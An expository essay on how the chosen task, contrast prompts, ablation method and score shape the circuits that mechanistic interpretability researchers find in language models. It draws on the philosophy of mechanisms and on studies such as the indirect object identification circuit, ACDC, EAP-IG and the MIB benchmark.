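# How the choice of task shapes the circuits found in neural networks

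## What is a mechanism a mechanism for, and what is a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network turn inputs into outputs. Much of this research identifies circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, usually a small one, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find a circuit, researchers must first choose the behaviour. They write prompts that call for it, decide what counts as a correct answer, and look for the parts of the network that affect how well it scores.

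Philosophers of science studied mechanistic explanations, mostly in biology, well before anyone looked for circuits in language models. The new mechanists among them hold that nobody can say what belongs to a mechanism without first saying what the mechanism is for. If they are right, and if circuits are mechanisms, then what belongs to a circuit depends on which behaviour researchers choose to explain, more than talk of "finding" circuits suggests. It is then fair to ask how much of a circuit comes from the network and how much from the researchers' choices.

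### Mechanisms and phenomena

New mechanism took shape in the late twentieth century, in reaction to the logical empiricist idea that to explain something is to derive it from laws of nature. Biologists seldom explain things that way. To explain how a cell makes proteins, they describe the parts involved and what those parts do to one another. Philosophers proposed competing definitions of a mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal version that many of them now accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. The phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity to be explained, here the making of proteins.

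The definition is deliberately permissive. A mechanism may work only once, and it need not serve any purpose. But the definition does exclude some things that matter for neural networks. A file of trained weights sitting on a disk is not a mechanism, because it does nothing. A correlation is not a mechanism either. If a unit inside a network becomes active whenever the input mentions France, that is only a reason to look for a mechanism. The words "responsible for" can be read in two ways. In some cases the phenomenon is the end point of a causal process, and the mechanism produces it. In others the phenomenon is a transformation of inputs into outputs, and the mechanism is whatever mediates between the two. The second reading suits neural networks better.

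The word "for" in the definition matters. The philosopher Stuart Glennan wrote in 1996 that one cannot "even identify a mechanism without saying what it is that the mechanism does", a thesis now called Glennan's law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Some philosophers and scientists of his time held that there could be a logic of testing hypotheses but not of discovering them. Kauffman (1971), in *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, replied that scientists often arrive at hypotheses in a fairly reasonable way. His example was articulation of parts explanation, in which a biologist explains what an organism does by showing how its parts work together. The biologist's view of what the organism is doing guides the division into parts, and a different view generally leads to a different division.

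On this account, relevance to the phenomenon determines what is part of a mechanism, so the mechanism has no boundary independent of that phenomenon.

The heart pumps blood and also makes the double thump that a doctor hears through a stethoscope. These two phenomena involve overlapping sets of parts, and which set counts as "the mechanism" depends on the phenomenon being studied. An explanation of the pumping includes the muscle of the ventricles, the electrical signal that makes the muscle cells contract in order, and the valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. An explanation of the sounds also includes the muscle, because its contraction drives the valves shut, and the valves, because their closing makes the leaflets, the blood and the surrounding walls vibrate. It also includes the chest wall, which carries the vibration to the stethoscope, but the wall's ability to carry sound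 is irrelevant to pumping. Valve replacement provides a rough test of the difference between the two explanations, since patients can often hear a mechanical valve click even though it passes blood well enough.

We choose whether to explain the heart's pumping or its thumping, but the mechanism's boundary also depends on facts that our choice does not settle, such as whether the chest wall carries sound. The phenomenon also has to exist, so there is no mechanism for witchcraft. Mechanists disagree about how much weight to give our choice and how much to give the world, and some limit which phenomena we can choose. The philosopher Justin Garson, for instance, requires that something like selection has favoured the parts for producing the phenomenon. By that standard, the heart contains a mechanism for pumping but not for thumping, because the sounds are a by-product.

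In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test of relevance that has shaped the debate since. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies inside the system, if changing the part's activity changes the phenomenon, and if changing the phenomenon changes what the part does. Interpretability researchers make both kinds of change. They disable a component and observe the behaviour, or they vary the prompt and observe the component. Critics noticed that changing the behaviour of a whole already involves changing its parts, so the two are not separate as cause and effect should be. Many now treat Craver's test as an account of the evidence for relevance, not of relevance itself. Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich later proposed that the components are whatever lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. On its own, this criterion includes too much of a language model, because the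 prompt has some influence on nearly every component and nearly every component has some effect on the answer. Researchers still have to decide how much effect is enough.

*Saving the Phenomena* (James Bogen and James Woodward, 1988) distinguishes phenomena from data. When an experimenter measures the melting point of lead, the data are the thermometer readings, which vary with the instrument, the purity of the sample and the observer's eye. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, even though there may be no reading of exactly that figure. Data are specific to one experimental set-up, but very different set-ups can detect the same phenomenon. A theory of metals explains the melting point but not the variation in the readings.

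A neural network's answers to a thousand prompts are data. The phenomenon is the capacity they are evidence for, such as recalling capital cities. If all the prompts share one sentence pattern, we cannot tell from the data whether the network recalls capitals in general or only completes that pattern. A circuit that accounts for the answers could be a mechanism for either.

### From tokens to a graph

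Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers have used heavily because of its modest size, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. After "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome". The difference between the two logits is a convenient score. A difference of 4 means "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "Rome" under the model, since *e*⁴ is roughly 55.

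Between tokens and logits, the model maintains a vector for every position in the prompt, in GPT-2 small a list of 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. If x is the vector at one position on entry to a layer, the layer performs two steps:

x′ = x + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

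x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. The model also rescales the vectors before each step, which complicates the arithmetic a little. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get the logits.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights, summing to one, for that position and all earlier ones, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the example, the last token is "is", which on its own carries no information about any country, so some head has to bring information from "France" to the end of the prompt. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Interpretability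 researchers often credit MLP layers with much of a model's factual recall, though the roles of MLP layers and attention heads overlap.

Because each component adds its output to a shared sum, the model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the components, and an edge connects one node to a later one if the first node's output is part of the second's input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and 12 MLP layers, which together with the input and the logits make 158 nodes. The number of edges depends on how the connections are described. Connecting every node to every later node that can receive its output gives 11,611 edges. Many researchers count more finely, because an attention head uses the residual stream in three ways. Two inputs set the attention weights, and the third supplies the information that the head moves. Counting a separate edge for each of these brings the total to 32,491.

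A circuit is a subset of this graph's nodes and edges that researchers say produces a given behaviour. One much-studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Kästner and Crook (2024) emphasise in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that engineers do not put circuits into the architecture. Engineers specify the layers and the learning rule, and circuits form during training, so a proposed circuit is a claim about what training did with the graph they designed.

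### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means replacing its output and measuring the change in the score. They can replace the output with zero, which removes everything the component contributes, including any constant that later layers depend on. They can use the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps the constant and removes what varies between prompts. Or they can use the component's output on another prompt, which is called activation patching.

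Patching uses two runs of a model, for example one on the prompt "The capital of France is" and one on a contrast prompt, "The capital of Italy is". A researcher records the components' outputs on both, then repeats the France run with one head's output replaced by its output from the Italy run. If the model now favours "Rome", or favours "Paris" much less, that head carried information about the country. The researcher can also insert an output from the France run into the Italy run to see whether "Paris" gains. The two directions can disagree. When two heads do the same job and either is enough, disabling one may change nothing, but inserting its output into the contrast run can reveal its role. Inserting one head's output may achieve nothing if two heads have to work together, even though disabling either would spoil the answer. A researcher can also patch a single edge by changing what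 one later component receives and leaving the rest of the stream alone.

The choice of contrast prompt affects which components appear in the circuit. Components that represent that the question is about a capital behave similarly on the France and Italy prompts, so swapping their outputs changes little and they tend to drop out of the circuit. With "The language of France is" as the contrast, those components appear in the circuit and the ones that carry "France" tend to drop out. The original prompt and its answer are the same in both cases, but the difference to be explained changes from why "Paris" and not "Rome" to why "Paris" and not "French". This is a change in the phenomenon, so by Glennan's law we can expect it to bring in different parts.

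Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they check it by ablating everything else and seeing how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score on the task, for example the average logit difference between right and wrong answers. G is the full graph, so m(G) is the score of the intact model. C is the circuit, and m(C) is the score when researchers ablate everything outside it. ∅ is the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the score with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) ensures that the circuit isn't credited with this baseline score.

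Suppose the intact model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the behaviour.

The value can exceed 1. If the circuit scores 4.7, f = 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. This happens when components outside the circuit lowered the score for the right answer in the intact model, so removing them raises it. A circuit that outperforms its model has left out something the model does, so 1.2 is not a better result than 1. The value can also fall below 0. If the circuit scores −0.2, f = −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2, and the selected components do worse than none at all. This would happen if the selection included parts that favour the wrong answer and omitted those that normally outweigh them.

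A faithfulness of exactly 1 can also mislead, because m is usually an average. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 on each of two prompts and the fully ablated model scores 0.5 on each. If the circuit scores 6.1 on one and 1.9 on the other, its average is 4.0 and its faithfulness is 1, even though it doesn't match the model's score on either prompt. Faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation, which sets the baseline m(∅). If another kind gave m(∅) = −4.0, a circuit that still scored 3.3 would have a faithfulness of 7.3 / 8.0, or about 0.91, instead of 0.8. And because the full graph always has a faithfulness of 1, a high value means little unless we also know how much of the network the circuit includes.

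### Behaviour and mechanism in the philosophy of interpretability

Philosophers have recently argued that this style of research is mechanistic in their sense of the word. Kästner and Crook begin by criticizing explainable AI, the wider field that builds tools to make automated decisions understandable. They object that its researchers tend to match one tool to one question, such as which features of a loan application swayed the outcome. They argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, and that biologists already have strategies for finding this out: breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, locating each one in a part, and rebuilding the system to test the explanation.

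Kästner and Crook illustrate the limits of behavioural testing with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Sticking a written label such as "phone" on an apple could lead CLIP to classify the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake. In their account, behaviour is what needs explaining, and knowing the model's internal organization is what lets researchers predict its behaviour on untried inputs.

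Their main case is older than most work on language models. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and described a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five early layers. They first tested whether the neurons responded to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. Using synthetic images, they found that the neurons still responded to curves when the colour and fill changed. This tested the phenomenon, meaning what the neurons did, and only indirectly tested how they did it. The team then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following their account of the circuit, and found that it responded much as the trained one did. Better evidence that a circuit has been understood would be hard to find, but the phenomenon was a narrow one in the early layers of a vision model, and the field has since turned largely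 to language models.

Kästner and Crook want explanations that capture a network's entire functional structure. This is hard to reconcile with Glennan's law, because a mechanism for the whole network needs a phenomenon that the whole network produces. In an image classifier, that might be classification. In a language model, the obvious candidate is predicting the next token, which includes recalling capital cities, closing brackets and nearly everything else the model does. Researchers who find that too broad will divide it into tasks, and the law then applies to each task separately.

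Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, says explicitly that scientists identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, and that explanation begins with a description of that phenomenon. He also addresses an objection the others mostly pass over, that a neural network may not be the right kind of thing to be a mechanism. It is a mathematical specification that ordinary computers simulate by multiplying matrices, while strict mechanists expect an account of concrete physical parts. One of his replies is that an explanation can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical details that make no difference to the question. That seems sufficient for circuits, since the choice of chip rarely matters to why a model answers "Paris".

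His other reply is that networks are mechanisms because their purpose is to compute. This argument is weaker for circuits. Engineers may have built the network to compute, or even to predict text, but it does not follow that performing whichever task a researcher has written prompts for is one of its functions. The minimal definition does not require a function, so circuits qualify as mechanisms more easily under it.

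*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument about behaviour. The search for a mechanism begins with a phenomenon, and researchers need behavioural work to find one and describe it properly. Williams and colleagues therefore think it misleading to present interpretability as a step beyond behavioural testing, as researchers often do, though they accept that many different algorithms can produce the same answers. Behaviour also helps narrow down the candidate mechanisms. Benchmark scores are a poor guide for this, so they recommend studying edge cases, the patterns in which a capacity breaks down, and errors that one algorithm would make and another would not. For example, if a model recalls capitals when the question names the country first but fails when it names the city first, the difference is evidence about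 how the model stores them.

Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Their argument rests mainly on levels of explanation. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit and a whole mechanism in an account of ion channels, and neither account is more real. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This argument is persuasive about levels, but it doesn't explain why two teams might study the same phenomenon at the same level, with attention heads and MLP layers as their parts, and still report different circuits. To explain that, the teams would have to compare their prompts, ablations and scores.

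## Which choices turn a behaviour into a circuit?

Indirect object identification suits such a comparison because the researchers who first studied it described their choices in detail and many others have since worked on the same circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name has already appeared twice. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other.

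### From sentences to 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects, each one token long. In every template, two people appear together, and then one gives or says something to the other. The set had no prompts with three people and none in the passive, so the phenomenon they studied is narrower than "finding indirect objects in English".

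"Interpretability in the Wild" mainly used the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one as its score. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The paper also recorded the probability of the right name, which averaged 49 per cent. These two scores can favour different components. If the right name is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John", a logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". On a prompt with both average values, "John" would get between 1 and 2 per cent, and about half the probability would go to other words, perhaps "the" or "them". A component that raises the logits of both names equally makes "Mary" more probable at the expense of those words but doesn't change the logit difference, so a search guided by the logit difference will tend to miss it.

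"Interpretability in the Wild" made its contrast prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer, but the sentence still calls for a name. To ablate a component, the paper replaced its output with its average over prompts like these, taken within each template so that every position kept its grammatical role. It rejected zeros as arbitrary and because they gave noisy results. It also rejected averaging over the original prompts. Those all contain a repeated name, so the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated, and the heads that supply this information could have looked unnecessary.

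They restricted the circuit to attention heads, since only heads move information between positions, and left the MLP layers running throughout. This choice excluded MLP layers that the behaviour needs. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together lowered it to −1.1.

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the logits using "path patching", which replaces a head's output with its value on the contrast prompt, but only along routes that reach a chosen destination without passing through another head. With the logits as the destination, they found three "name mover" heads, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. Next they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which steer attention away from the repeated name. The S-inhibition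 heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. Two "duplicate token" heads detect it directly, and two "induction" heads detect it with the help of two "previous token" heads. They later added three weaker heads to the duplicate token and induction groups. Two "negative name movers" reduce the score by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

The researchers found the last eight heads by ablating all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Most of these "backup name movers" have little effect in the intact model, so someone who ablated one head at a time would probably have left them out. Wang and colleagues kept the eight with an effect above 2 per cent and described the selection as arbitrary. That brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes, though the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the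 Wild* gives 28. The circuit's relative size also depends on the unit of counting. The 26 heads are 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1 per cent of the pairs of head and token position, the figure the researchers report.

The researchers then tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 0.46 lower than in the intact model, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the score. (This version of faithfulness doesn't subtract the score of the fully ablated model.) To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared their scores. The scores were close when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap grew to as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original score.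 In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent in some setting.

A simpler circuit shows how little the first test can settle. Wang and colleagues built it from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three weaker ones. Its score was within 0.1 of the intact model's, closer than the full circuit's. The negative heads help explain why. Removing both of them from the full circuit raised its score from about 3.1 to 4.07, above the intact model's. Whether to keep them depends on whether a researcher wants the highest score or a circuit that matches everything the model does.

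Wang and colleagues still have evidence that their circuit is real. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John, it made that mistake only 0.4 per cent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result would be surprising if detecting repetition were only an artefact of their templates.

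### Why "Mary" rather than "John"?

The contrast prompts also call for a name, so Wang and colleagues were asking why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", not why it answers with a name at all. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued around 1990 that a contrastive explanation like this must cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the case of the other. It leaves out causes common to both cases, however much the outcome depends on them. Patching leaves them out too, as the France and Italy prompts showed.

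An invented network has three components. The name-due detector adds 6 to the logit of every name if a name should come next. The repeat detector outputs whether the first or second name in the sentence is repeated, and the copier adds 4 to the logit of the other name. The rest of the network always gives "the" a logit of 5. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the logits are 10 for "Mary", 6 for "John" and every other name, and 5 for "the". The table shows how much the score falls when a researcher replaces one component's output with its output on each of three contrast prompts.

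| Question and score | Contrast prompt | Name-due detector | Repeat detector | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why "Mary" rather than "John"? (score 4) | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Why "Mary" rather than "Anna"? (score 4) | When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Why "Mary" rather than "the"? (score 5) | When Mary and John went to the store, John walked through | 6 | 0 | 0 |

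In the first row, the swapped output moves the copier's 4 points to "John", so "Mary" goes from leading by 4 to trailing by 4. In the second, the repeat detector outputs "second" on both prompts, so swapping its output has no effect. The detector and copier produced the whole effect in the first row, but they have no effect in the third because both prompts repeat the same name in the same place.

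The three rows give three different circuits, and the first and third share no components. None is mistaken, since each is for a different phenomenon, but calling any of them "the circuit for answering Mary" would hide this difference. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real prompts. It says that if the contrast prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from simply producing the right name.

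The circuit depends on the score as well as the contrast. Suppose the researcher sets the name-due detector to zero but still uses the difference between "Mary" and "John" as the score. Both names lose 6 points, so the score stays at 4 and the detector looks irrelevant, even though the model would now answer "the".

Real components are less tidy, but their measured effects shift in the same way. Wang and colleagues used this to find out what information the four S-inhibition heads pass on. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they used outputs from prompts with the two opening names swapped, it fell to −0.99, meaning that the model on average preferred the wrong name. The heads evidently carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and position matters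 more. A researcher who used only the first contrast would have greatly underestimated the heads' importance.

### Automated methods

Wang and colleagues did much of their searching by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that such studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch until they have removed everything they can. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), but a person still has to make the other choices.

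ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what each carries with its value on the contrast prompt, and checks how far the output moves away from the intact model's. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC averages it over all the prompts. If G is the full graph, H the graph that remains so far and e the edge under test, ACDC deletes e when

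D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the average divergence and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On one task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, and no value is correct in itself. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also matter, because each deletion changes the graph used to test the next edge. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case. The metric had a larger effect. When they used the logit difference on indirect object identification, ACDC missed the negative name movers, whose removal improves that score. When they used the divergence, which increases with a change in either direction, ACDC recovered them, but only at very small values of τ.

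ACDC is slow because it needs a fresh run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects together from gradients. If z is what an edge carries on the original prompt and z′ what it carries on the contrast prompt, the estimated change in the score m is

s = (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

EAP estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the size of the swap by the rate at which the score responds to small changes. This assumes that the rate, or gradient, stays constant throughout the swap. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that EAP struggles when the gradient is zero. Suppose an edge has z = 2 and z′ = 0, and the score is 4z up to z = 1 and stays at 4 above that. Patching the edge would lower the score from 4 to 0, but EAP estimates no effect because the score is flat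 at z = 2.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For the invented edge, the gradients at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. The estimated change is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2, much nearer to the true −4. Using more points would bring the estimate closer but take more computation.

These methods score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the top-ranked edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers generally keep the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness, commonly 80 per cent or more, on held-out prompts. Averaging hides differences between prompts. An edge with an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest scores 0.1, the same as an edge with an effect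 of 0.1 on every prompt. An edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half scores zero. Rai and colleagues object that the procedure returns one circuit per dataset without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

### How far the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much a faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. They listed six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, at which token positions, whether to start from the original or the contrast prompt, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Among the seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

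They then re-tested the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 per cent. Scores were much higher when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes. Scores were lower when they substituted values from individual contrast prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. The combination that best represents Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

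Even with the method fixed, the circuit scored higher on prompts that began with the subject's name than on those that began with the indirect object's. The score also depended on when the averaging was done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage. If the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, this gives 4.5 / 5, or 90 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 150, gives 112.5 per cent. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few values in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably where the intact model's logit difference was close to zero.

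A substituted value can add information as well as remove it. Another circuit they re-tested recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When every component was set to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the values came from a contrast prompt about a player of a different sport, the model was never right, because those values pointed to the wrong sport. The circuit also scored zero on this test. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed it, because they wanted to locate where recall happens and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

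Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known in advance, because a program called Tracr compiled it directly into the weights. The network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Conmy and colleagues had used it to test ACDC, which recovered the expected circuit perfectly when they patched with zeros but did badly when they patched with values from contrast prompts. Miller and colleagues traced the difference to an edge from which the network uses only the position of each letter, which is the same on every prompt. Patching with values from a contrast prompt leaves that information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas patching with zeros destroys it. When they took the circuit appropriate to contrast prompts as the right answer, ACDC and two other methods recovered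 it perfectly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions, and knowing the algorithm does not settle that.

Miller and colleagues draw the same lesson for indirect objects. They recommend zero ablation to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to take that for granted. Only some of the six choices and other variations they tested change the question in this way. Changing the number of prompts in the average, or the order of averaging and dividing, changes only how the phenomenon is measured. Some choices are mistakes. They argue that researchers who claim that particular edges make up a circuit should test the claim by ablating edges.

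A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which edges the evaluation keeps. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges, using circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised the circuits' accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

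### Fixing the choices in a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods without each team making its own choices. It tests circuit-finding methods on four tasks, including indirect object identification, and on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed contrast prompt, and the score is the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts. A private test set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

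MIB also avoids choosing a single threshold. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of each. It then reports two numbers, where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that score highly. The second, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is best at 0 and penalizes a circuit for doing better or worse than the model. Using both measures separates the two aims that conflict over the negative name movers. However, small circuits count for little, because sizes up to 10 per cent cover only a tenth of the range. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges and all of it with more, its CMD would be 0.1, which is close to the best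 score, although researchers usually hope for circuits far smaller than 10 per cent.

EAP-IG did best on average, but the choice of ablation still mattered a lot. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with contrast prompts and 0.29 with average values, compared with 0.75 for edges chosen at random. Mueller and colleagues expected contrast prompts to have an advantage because the benchmark also uses them for its own test. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit for the task and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In that network, EAP scored 0.78 with average values and 0.73 with contrast prompts. The difference is small and comes from one network, but it suggests that much of the gap on GPT-2 small comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

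## Does one task have one mechanism?

Agreeing on prompts, ablations and scores makes circuits easier to compare, but it doesn't answer the objection from Rai and colleagues that the usual search returns one circuit whether or not the model handles every prompt the same way. People assign a prompt about Mary and John to the same task as one about "Person X" and "Person Y" because they see the same problem in both, but a network might solve them by different means. Researchers can look for such differences by testing transfer, which means measuring the faithfulness of a circuit found on one set of prompts on another set.

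### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

An early test of this kind used the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which dropping the repeated name should fail. Some prompts repeat both names by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, much as Wang and colleagues had done. Others mention Mary three times and John twice, so dropping the most repeated name would give the answer "John".

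GPT-2 small did worse on these prompts but still tended to answer "Mary". Its average logit difference fell from 3.48 on the original prompts to 2.12 with two mentions of Mary and 1.23 with three. The circuit's average logit difference hardly fell, and was 3.17 with three mentions. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 0.90 on the original prompts, 1.29 with two mentions and 2.59 with three.

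Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. In the intact model, the heads that detect repetition receive information about both repeated names, and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit includes only the path from the second "John" to those heads, because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the competing signal from "Mary", and the circuit suppresses the right name every time, through a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

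When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with an edge overlap of 92 per cent for two mentions of Mary and 85 per cent for three. They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the original circuit's faithfulness of 2.59 makes it a poor account of the model on these prompts. The few edges it lacks lower the model's confidence in its answer. Later work on more tasks and larger models found that circuits transferred less consistently.

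### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues first mixed two tasks deliberately, to test whether the usual circuit search would reveal the mixture. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and then asks about one of them. For example, a prompt might say that medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, then end with "Box D contains the" for the model to complete. They used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each from 600 prompts and with 5 per cent of the model's edges.

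| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. The mixture circuit combines most of one separate circuit with part of the other. Of its edges, 28 per cent appear in both separate circuits, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 2 per cent in neither.

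All three circuits have about the same number of edges, so these percentages also imply that the mixed circuit contains only about 43 per cent of the addition circuit. It scores just as well on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges can be replaced with others without lowering the score. A budget of 5 per cent evidently leaves room for a second mechanism.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it combines separate mechanisms, because faithfulness only measures whether the selected parts are enough. Suppose addition uses parts A and B, and entity binding uses C and D. If researchers keep all four and ablate the rest of the network, each prompt still has the two parts it needs, and the other two make little difference to it. Faithfulness will be close to 1 on addition, entity binding and any mixture of them. It would also be close to 1 if all four parts worked together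 on every prompt. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove parts from inside the circuit and measure the effect on each kind of prompt separately.

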